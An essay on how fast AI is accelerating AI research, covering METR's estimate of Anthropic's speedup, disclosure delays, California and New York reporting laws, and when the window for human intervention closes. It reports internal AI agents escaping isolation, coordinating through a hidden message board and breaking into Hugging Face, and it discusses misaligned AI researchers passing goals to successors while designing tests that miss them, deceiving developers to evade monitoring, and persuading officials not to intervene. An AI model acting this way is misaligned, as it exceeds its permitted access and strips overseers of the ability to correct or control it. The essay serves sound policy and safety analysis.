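METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute and thought that factors other than AI had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and 80 percent of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project's forecasters settled on the same month.

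Some of the interviews suggest how this happens. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

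A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in how fast researchers work, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. Compute is growing at its old pace, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. If they used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
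2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to go four to nine times as far.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the gain in labor has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra finds some support for the last figure in informal Slack polls, where Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR considered the polls, in which people voted with emoji, very loose evidence.

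Even if the staff are right about themselves, the polls are also consistent with several rates of overall progress. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, a twelvefold gain in labor makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress run 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, which is in the middle of METR's range. METR's own alternative to the AI Futures Model gives labor an exponent nearer 0.2. With that exponent, the same gain makes algorithms improve only about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress run 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which is at the lower end of the range.

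### What the assessment leaves open

The benchmark estimate varies considerably with the method. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and Brinsa reports that most of these fitted the data about equally well. The published confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

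After METR published, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread begun that year. OpenAI's scores on the public index also began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because AI agents weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't start climbing faster until late 2025. Each company's pace has doubled once, so Anthropic's speedup may be a delayed effect of reasoning models.

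METR concedes that other factors mattered in late 2025, but argues that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that claim, so outsiders have to take METR's word for it. METR's staff do not seem to have set out to find a large effect. Mowshowitz notes that they hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

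The assessment also covers only one company and tasks with clear answers, so it gives little evidence about research taste. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still thinks the central finding is significant, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

If the window opens when AI does part of the research, it is probably already open. Davidson roughly guesses that a speedup of 1.8 corresponds to AI doing about 40 percent of the tasks in AI research, twice his starting level of 20 percent. Even METR's low figure of 1.3 matches his guess for that starting level. If nostalgebraist is right, AI accounts for much less of the speedup, and it is harder to say when the window opens.

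Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that AI would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it by the end of that year. If so, people would have a little over two years from October 2025 before AI research no longer needed humans, and more than half of that time would be gone by December 2026.

### A company's own warning line

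Anthropic already treats partial automation as a warning point. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

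Anthropic has changed the definition several times. An earlier version used roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective training compute in one year. Anthropic estimated that the effective training compute of the world's best model had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024, so two years' growth would be 35 squared, or roughly 1,000-fold. A later version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant that AI capabilities advanced twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, and Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

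The choice between those readings moves the date of the threshold by months. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of capabilities takes roughly a tenfold gain in labor. Doubling researchers' output takes only a twofold gain, and Anthropic may have passed that in the spring. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

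METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about this risk twice. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. In its May review METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that checks only whether AI can replace its researchers can miss this earlier acceleration, which brings full automation sooner.

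Anthropic's next risk report, out by August, did measure acceleration. According to SiliconANGLE, the company described the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic said it hadn't crossed this threshold but was less confident about that than before. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one indicator in the private report.

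In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

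One reason to doubt Cotra's reading is that Anthropic's policy and METR use different baselines. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, while METR compared it with Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the ways its figure could be too high. If the baseline was slow, Anthropic could have doubled that pace without doubling its fastest one. METR's lower result of 1.4, which includes all developers, is well below the threshold.

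### Where does partial automation begin?

Davidson had no special reason to choose 20 percent over 10 or 30. The deeper problem with using a percentage of tasks is that people keep inventing new tasks as machines take over old ones. Davidson suggests that we may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive work that people did in 1700, when most of them farmed. That did not bring us close to automating the rest. If AI research went the same way, a window that opened at 20 percent could stay open for decades, and a government could not tell from its opening when to act. Full coding automation is at least an endpoint, though people may struggle to recognize it, as the previous section showed.

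One reply is to define the opening by speed, so that the window opens when AI makes research progress 1.5, 2 or 3 times as fast. This avoids deciding what counts as a task. The multiplier is still a choice, but it has a meaning that a percentage lacks, because a government that knows how fast it can act could work out which multiplier would leave it too little time.

This reply works only if someone can measure the multiplier, and different measures of one company give very different numbers. The amount of code people write at Anthropic rose eightfold, but the company says in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts quantity and not quality. The Slack polls, which measure how fast people feel they work, gave 12. METR's benchmark analysis, which measures how quickly the models improve, gave 1.9. A large change in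 one of these measures can accompany a small change in another.

A question about productivity can be read in several ways. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a strict definition. Under it, the company would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considered a gain that large very unlikely. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey on AI use reported a median speedup of 3 times but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR expects speed to overstate value, and it had doubts about the size of the answers in general.

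The survey suggests that the gain in value is rising. Respondents answered the same question for each date, putting the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecasting 2.5x for March 2027. This trend is probably more reliable than any single level, because people who exaggerate by the same amount each year still get the direction right. But if a window opens at a particular multiplier, its timing depends on the level.

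Measurement may also get worse as AI improves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. According to METR, new models increasingly score near the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes it harder to tell how much better the latest one is.

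A change of pace also takes time to detect. Anthropic's trend bent around October 2025, and METR published its estimate thirteen months later, after a year of further scores. Anthropic's threshold partly allows for this delay, because the company can meet it by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one, so it can act sooner but must rely on a forecast to do so.

METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 covers every multiplier that people might reasonably choose for opening the window. A government that opened it at 1.5 would probably judge it open today, and one that waited for 3 would probably judge it still closed, but neither could be sure.

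## Opening the window when governments and the public know

Governments and the public can't respond to a milestone until they know about it, so on this view the window opens for them when they find out, however early the capability arrived. If a company automated its research in January and officials found out in June, forecasters would count the months in between as part of takeoff, but officials couldn't have responded during them. The company's managers and staff learn first, so their window is longer.

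If insiders have a window of length W, and outsiders learn of the opening event after a delay D, then

W(outsiders) = W − D

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast, the median dates for the superhuman coder and superintelligence are thirteen months apart. If governments and the public learn about the coder three months late, they have ten months to act before superintelligence. If the window closes at the superhuman AI researcher instead, about four months after the coder, they have roughly one month. AI also advances further during the delay if research is already fast. Three months brings fifteen months' worth of ordinary progress if research is 5 times faster than normal, and more than six years' worth if it is 25 times faster.

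### Worry, knowledge and willingness

People use "awareness" to mean general worry about AI, knowledge that AI has passed a particular milestone, or willingness to act, and any of these can exist without the others.

General worry about AI is already widespread in the United States. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling center AP-NORC found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can have these worries without knowing anything about research automation. Both polls also predate METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speedup, so hardly any respondents could have known of it.

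The essay *Warning shots* uses Sputnik as an example of knowledge turning vague worry into action. Most Americans had some idea of Soviet advances, including a test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957, but the news made little impression until the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit. Less than a year later Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled.

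That was a quick response, but it would be slow for a short takeoff. If Congress learned of a superhuman coder after three months and then took eleven months to pass a law, the law would come fourteen months after the milestone, a month later than the 2025 forecast's median date for superintelligence. Sputnik was also easy to confirm, while a company can automate its research without anyone outside noticing.

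Governments and the public may know about a danger and still be unwilling to act on it. Barnett suggests that the danger of AI that automates research may be less apparent than the danger of AI that could cause harm directly. He also lists society's growing dependence on AI as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain it, and rates that dependence as difficult to reverse. If he is right, governments and the public could become less willing to intervene even as they learn more about the danger.

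Governments can also be willing to act before they know that a milestone has been reached, which weakens the case for waiting. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to tell when the point of no return arrives, so he recommends that governments take relatively modest steps now to keep their options open. General worry is enough to justify those steps. Knowing that a milestone has been reached matters most for drastic measures, such as halting training, that few governments would take without evidence.

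### How far behind are outsiders?

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff widely used the company's Mythos model in the later stages of its development. But internal use isn't always secret. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and reported a large jump in the model's hacking ability.

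The delay varies a great deal with the kind of report:

- **A company's own figures, about one month.** Anthropic's staff measured how much of the company's research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, the share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, and Anthropic published the figures in September.
- **An outside review, about four months.** In November METR published its review of the risk from the models that Anthropic had on July 15.
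- **A change of trend, about thirteen months.** This was the gap between the bend in Anthropic's benchmark scores and METR's estimate of it.

Even the shortest of these delays can matter. Someone who relied on the March figure until September would have thought that AI did almost none of this work unsupervised, when it was doing a quarter. Publication may not settle the question either, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's evidence that AI was the main cause of the speedup.

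Companies have reasons to withhold details of internal use, which Charnock and colleagues note could reveal how a company works or tip off competitors about a new model long before its release. They suggest that companies give sensitive details to regulators and auditors, and either publish summaries or wait a short time before publishing more. They also propose that companies report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Under this scheme, the window would open for regulators before it opened for the public.

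Disclosure could also make the window close sooner. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power toward internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own. That is a reason to tell regulators before the public, though doing so doesn't help if the regulators' response soon makes the news public.

Outsiders learned much faster about an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had assigned hacking tests to about 1,200 internal AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of the models involved was still secret at the time, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on the public reaction.

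A Reuters report quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* dates the start of the escape to July 9 and the attack to July 11. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack five days later, on July 16, and by July 22 journalists were writing about OpenAI's part in it. But when a company automates its research, there may be no victim to tell the public.

### What companies have to report

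Laws could shorten the delay by setting deadlines, as California and New York have done for companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish safety frameworks and regularly submit summaries of the risk from their internal use of models. California's rules are in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, and New York's are in the RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement in New York begins in January 2027.

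| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of concluding that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use (only above $500 million in revenue) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts |
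| First annual report to lawmakers about incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York's deadline is twelve days shorter, and it is harder to avoid because a company can't postpone it by delaying its own conclusion. At a multiplier of 25, about ten months of ordinary progress would happen in those twelve days.

But neither incident deadline covers a research milestone. Both states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

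1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the result is death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Behavior that a test was designed to bring out doesn't count.

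None of these incidents is defined by an AI's level of ability. A company could replace all its researchers with AI and have no incident to report, as long as nobody was hurt and no model deceived it in this way.

The summaries of risk from internal use are a more promising route. A company above the revenue line must summarize any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A company that thinks automated research makes loss of control more likely would probably mention it, but one that sees no connection could leave it out. Neither would have to state how much of its research AI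 does.

The states also let companies choose the ability thresholds in the safety frameworks they must publish and follow. Anthropic has a threshold for accelerated research, so it must assess whether it has crossed that threshold, but a competitor without one has no such duty.

The summaries reach few people. Both states limit them to staff who need or are authorized to see them, and exempt them from public records laws. New York's officials may pass them to other parts of government. California's provision for informing the legislature, the governor and federal agencies mentions incident reports and whistleblower reports but not these summaries. Companies must publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to outsiders, so a model that a company keeps for internal use doesn't require one.

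The Hugging Face attack was an early test of these laws. Writers at the Institute for Law & AI concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under state law, and that any required report would have needed very little information. If a model can break into another company without clearly triggering a report, a quiet advance in a model's research ability is even less likely to trigger one.

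European rules go a little further. Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including in developing other models, but doesn't specify what the description must contain. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard indicators, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms are improving. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that by the time AI can dramatically speed up improvement in catastrophic capabilities, developers should be quickly telling their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that result. This would at least link a duty to report to the automation of research.

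### What researchers expected to see

A reporting law needs indicators, and AI researchers have suggested some. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and how governments should respond.

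When asked what would signal rapid acceleration or change their minds, eight of the researchers named coding ability, often measured by the length of tasks AI can finish alone. One wanted to see 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Five named demonstrations, such as AI training a model by itself or discovering a new algorithm, even if not reliably. Others suggested researchers becoming ten times as productive, companies no longer needing researchers, or people losing any ability to understand how a model works.

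Outsiders could notice some of these events more easily than others. Companies tend to publicize demonstrations, and independent testers can measure coding ability once a model is public. Productivity is visible mainly inside the company. Two researchers named a company's decision to keep its best models to itself as one of the events, and outsiders might notice that only because the company stopped releasing models.

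Many of the researchers expected that to happen. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, a fifth expected companies to release them, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. Field and colleagues also report a broader expectation, shared by 17 of 25, that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

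The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a released model would help competitors. In ten interviews, people also said that computing power spent on customers is unavailable for research. But in ten, people said that companies need revenue and investment, which gives them a reason to sell what they have. One startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy because holding a model back is expensive.

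The study is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, partly from a training program in AI safety, so people already interested in the subject may be overrepresented. One author coded most of the themes alone, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. The interviews took place before most of Anthropic's recent speedup.

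The researchers disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger behind it. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They thought governments should first make sure they can see what is happening, then decide how to respond as it develops. The delay before outsiders learn of developments matters more under this approach, because the response depends entirely on what governments can see.

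### Will there be an alarm?

Even good indicators may not produce agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, made the best-known argument for this in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

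Yudkowsky's explanation is that people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argued that AI would never supply an equivalent, because people can always dismiss an impressive result by deciding that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did when a computer won at chess.

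Experts might not give much warning. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Yudkowsky also thought that the signs AI researchers were waiting for, such as seeing how to build general AI with current tools, would appear only at the very end.

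In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) replied that real fire alarms don't work this way, because people often ignore them. In one experiment, participants went on filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang. When alarms do work, it may be because they carry some authority or give cautious people an excuse to leave. Weaker signals can do the same to a lesser degree, so awareness of AI risk could build without a single decisive alarm.

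Events since then support Grace's view of general worry about AI, which people can now raise without embarrassment. Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about AI, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have put their names to Chan and colleagues' warning about an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's argument has held up better on knowledge of particular milestones. Chan and colleagues describe several demonstrations of the kind that Field and colleagues' interviewees had named, including an automated system that wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a conference workshop. None settled how close full automation was. People also still disagree about why Anthropic's progress sped up.

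The Hugging Face attack had a similarly mixed reception. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some security experts recalled thinking that only a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", would make policymakers act. A writer for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, accepted that the attack was real but thought OpenAI had turned it into an advertisement for the power of its models. Both reactions are reasonable, so it is hard for any one event to produce agreement.

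### Why economic growth may be a late signal

Economic growth might be a better alarm in some ways, because governments already measure it and a big enough change would be hard to dismiss as hype. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. But even the four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 percent a year, many times the current rate.

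Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come before AI speeds up economic growth. Speeding up growth takes time because factories have to produce new machines and AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces. Taking power might require much less. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to transform the economy, but it might be enough to guide a political faction. A badly designed system might only need to persuade officials that its safeguards worked and that its critics were too cautious. Governments in a cold war could also keep their best AI off the market, which would hold growth down.

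Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. People who waited for growth to rise before reacting would have been about 150 years late.

One critic replied that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew nearly three times as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better signal than world output. He thought the share prices of AI companies would also be significantly better, though still not great. Share prices may move years before output does because investors can respond to what they expect AI to do, but prices also move for many other reasons.

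Kokotajlo argues that growth could speed up years before the point of no return or only after it, and that nobody knows which will happen. A government that waits for growth figures therefore can't know whether it will have any window to intervene.

### Putting a date on awareness

The obvious objection to starting the window when governments and the public know is that awareness spreads gradually and no capability model can forecast it. The AI Futures Project, for example, has no trend it can extend to predict when a president will understand the implications of an automated coder.

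Forecasters can partly get around this by choosing an event with a date, such as a company's disclosure, a legally required report, or a legislative hearing. They should match the event to the people whose window they are measuring. A confidential summary informs a few state officials, a news report informs the public, and a hearing suggests that lawmakers are at least considering action. Any of these can mislead. For example, Hugging Face's disclosure has an exact date but revealed little about how much of OpenAI's research was being done by AI.

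When a law requires regular reports, officials can work out the longest delay it allows, whereas nobody can predict the date of a leak like the one in the AI 2027 story. If states required companies to report research milestones in their summaries every three months, a milestone could go unreported for up to three months, and officials would then need time to read the summary and pass it on.

Governments can also shorten this delay more easily than they can slow AI development. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside AI companies, much as US regulators station inspectors at nuclear plants. If that cut the delay from three months to two weeks, outsiders would gain about eleven weeks even if AI research continued at the same pace.

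## Closing the window at superhuman researchers or superintelligence

People who tie the window's close to a level of AI ability mostly choose either the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), when a company no longer needs human researchers, or a later milestone on the way to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Those who choose SAR think humans could lose their chance to intervene while the AI is still doing research inside one company, whereas those who choose a later milestone think humans could hand over AI research and still take it back.

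### The case for closing at SAR

Human researchers can hold a company back only while it still needs them. Once AI can do the research alone, a handful of managers can decide how fast to go.

Those managers would also lose more progress by being cautious. At the 2025 forecast's multiplier for SAR, a two-week pause to examine a new model would mean giving up nearly a year of progress at the ordinary pace. A company with competitors close behind would be tempted to let AI do the examining too.

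The most serious worry is that a SAR with unintended goals could pass them on to its successor. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a SAR, meaning to make sure it has the goals its developers intend. They think that using a misaligned one to build better AI would put people in an extremely bad position. A SAR would choose its successor's training data, write the code and design the tests, so it could give the successor its own goals and design tests that miss them. The successor would then do the same work for the next model. People would need to catch the problem in the first SAR, because after that AI would have produced most of the evidence they relied on.

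Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR built in the near future, and maybe the model itself. In that case, the company that built the first SAR could shut it down without ending the danger.

This argument is strongest if the first SAR is misaligned. If its goals are sound, people may still be able to use it to change course, though they would have to decide whether to trust it before they could be sure. Even if it is misaligned, a company that noticed early could turn it off, delete its successors and go back to an older model. SAR is therefore a good deadline for making AI researchers trustworthy, but the argument doesn't rule out intervention afterwards.

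### The case for a later close

A SAR would end the dependence on people in AI research but not in other sectors. It would still run on chips people make, in buildings people guard, using electricity from power plants people operate. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) uses farming as an example. Tractors and combine harvesters do most of the heavy work, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and people would starve. The same is true of every other major sector.

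Cotra therefore separates AI research from AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. Writing on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that AI that does research better without people than with them could learn production skills from far less data than today's systems need, but would still have to wait for enough robots and other machines. Until then, people could cut the power, and courts and police could order a company to do so.

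A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) could threaten those powers in a way that a SAR might not. It would match the best human lawyers, strategists and negotiators as well as the best AI researchers, so it could be very good at persuading people not to use their powers.

But reaching TED-AI wouldn't mean that AI had replaced everyone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model, requires a TED-AI to be able to fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It only has to be able to do any 10 percent of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. If a system only just met that standard, all of the country's AI computing power might be enough for about a fifth of remote jobs. People would still do the rest, along with every job that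 has to be done in person, such as running a power plant or serving in the army.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes a related point about employment, arguing that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring takeoff by its effects on the physical world, such as how many years' worth of progress in batteries, materials or robotics happens in one calendar year. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect human-level AI to arrive soon but transform the world slowly. If those people are right, the window could stay open long after TED-AI.

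The window could close at the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which falls between SAR and ASI, because people could no longer check its work. A SAR only has to match the best human researchers in judgment, so they could follow its reasoning in whatever sample they had time to read. A SIAR's judgment would be so far above theirs that they might not be able to tell its good ideas from its bad ones, however long they spent.

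ASI is the latest of these closing points. People would have little chance of intervening successfully against a misaligned ASI that didn't want them to, so ASI is an outer limit and a poor date to plan around. In the AI Futures Model's simulations, ASI can arrive a few months after SAR, or much later if progress stalls until more computing power is available. Nobody can know in advance whether choosing ASI over SAR adds months or many years to the window.

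### What counts as full automation of AI research?

Closing the window at SAR also requires defining SAR, and forecasters have used several definitions. The table also includes Cotra's definition of "full automation of AI R&D", a similar milestone.

| Definition | When an AI meets it |
|---|---|
| SAR, April 2025 (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | It does the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, and 5 percent of the company's computing power can run 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. |
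| SAR, December 2025 (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*) | Its research taste is as good as that of a staff made up entirely of people as skilled as the top researcher. |
| SAR, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. |
| Full automation, 2026 (Cotra) | If the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent. |

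The April 2025 definition is the hardest to meet because it covers speed and cost as well as skill. Suppose an AI matched the best researcher, but the company could afford only as many copies as it had researchers, each working at human speed. To meet the 2025 definition, the company would need 30 times as many copies, each working 30 times as fast, or 900 times as much work for the same money. If the cost of a given amount of AI work fell tenfold with each year of ordinary progress, which is an invented figure, the company would meet the definition in about three years at the ordinary pace. At a multiplier of 10, it would take about three and a half months.

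AI could meet the November 2026 definition and Cotra's in either order, because Lifland and colleagues compare the AI with people who have no AI, while Cotra compares it with people and AI working together.

For example, if a company's ordinary staff without AI work at a pace of 1 and the world's best researchers without AI could reach 6, an AI that reaches 6 by itself is a SAR on the November 2026 definition. If the staff and that AI together reach 20, firing the staff would slow progress by 70 percent, so AI research is still far from fully automated in Cotra's sense. If together they reach only 7, firing the staff would slow it by 14 percent, and AI research has already passed Cotra's milestone.

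This matters because the argument that the window closes at SAR assumes that the company no longer needs its researchers. A company that would lose 70 percent of its pace by firing them has a strong reason to keep them, and they could still object or resign. Cotra's definition fits the argument better than the November 2026 one, and Cotra's stricter milestone, supremacy, fits it better still. At supremacy, research would go faster without people, just as a strong chess program plays better without a human partner.

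Cotra also defines two lower bars. At adequacy, AI could make some research progress without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people. In April 2026 Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. A company might not notice adequacy, because nobody would hand research over to an AI that could barely do it.

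Cotra's definition has its own weakness because it counts progress on benchmarks. An AI could keep raising benchmark scores after the staff had left while doing badly at research whose value is hard to measure.

### The November 2026 forecasts

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters reported that their timelines had barely changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's report and calculated that it put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

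They reached the SAR forecast by several methods, which gave a wide range of dates:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per point on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* | July or December 2027 |
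| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedups that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year and so puts a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) sometime in 2027. The model applies only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

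As of early December 2026, the earliest date in the table leaves under three months before SAR, and the latest leaves about a year and a half. The straight-line forecast of research taste has two dates because the result depends on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its settings. The forecast based on index points gives December if the speedups staff report are accurate, and July if AI did no meaningful research work a year ago and all the acceleration has come since.

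The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from the few model runs that had predicted such a large speedup. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

The mid-2028 forecast could be too early because people may exaggerate how much AI helps them. It could also be too late because the method, like several of the others, ignores the way automation speeds up further automation.

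Most of the methods also depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data, so their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If METR overestimated how much AI is contributing, several of the dates would move later.

Tadepalli thinks METR did. METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover experiment compute, and a company has good reason to give its researchers more of that as they become more productive. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the growth of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

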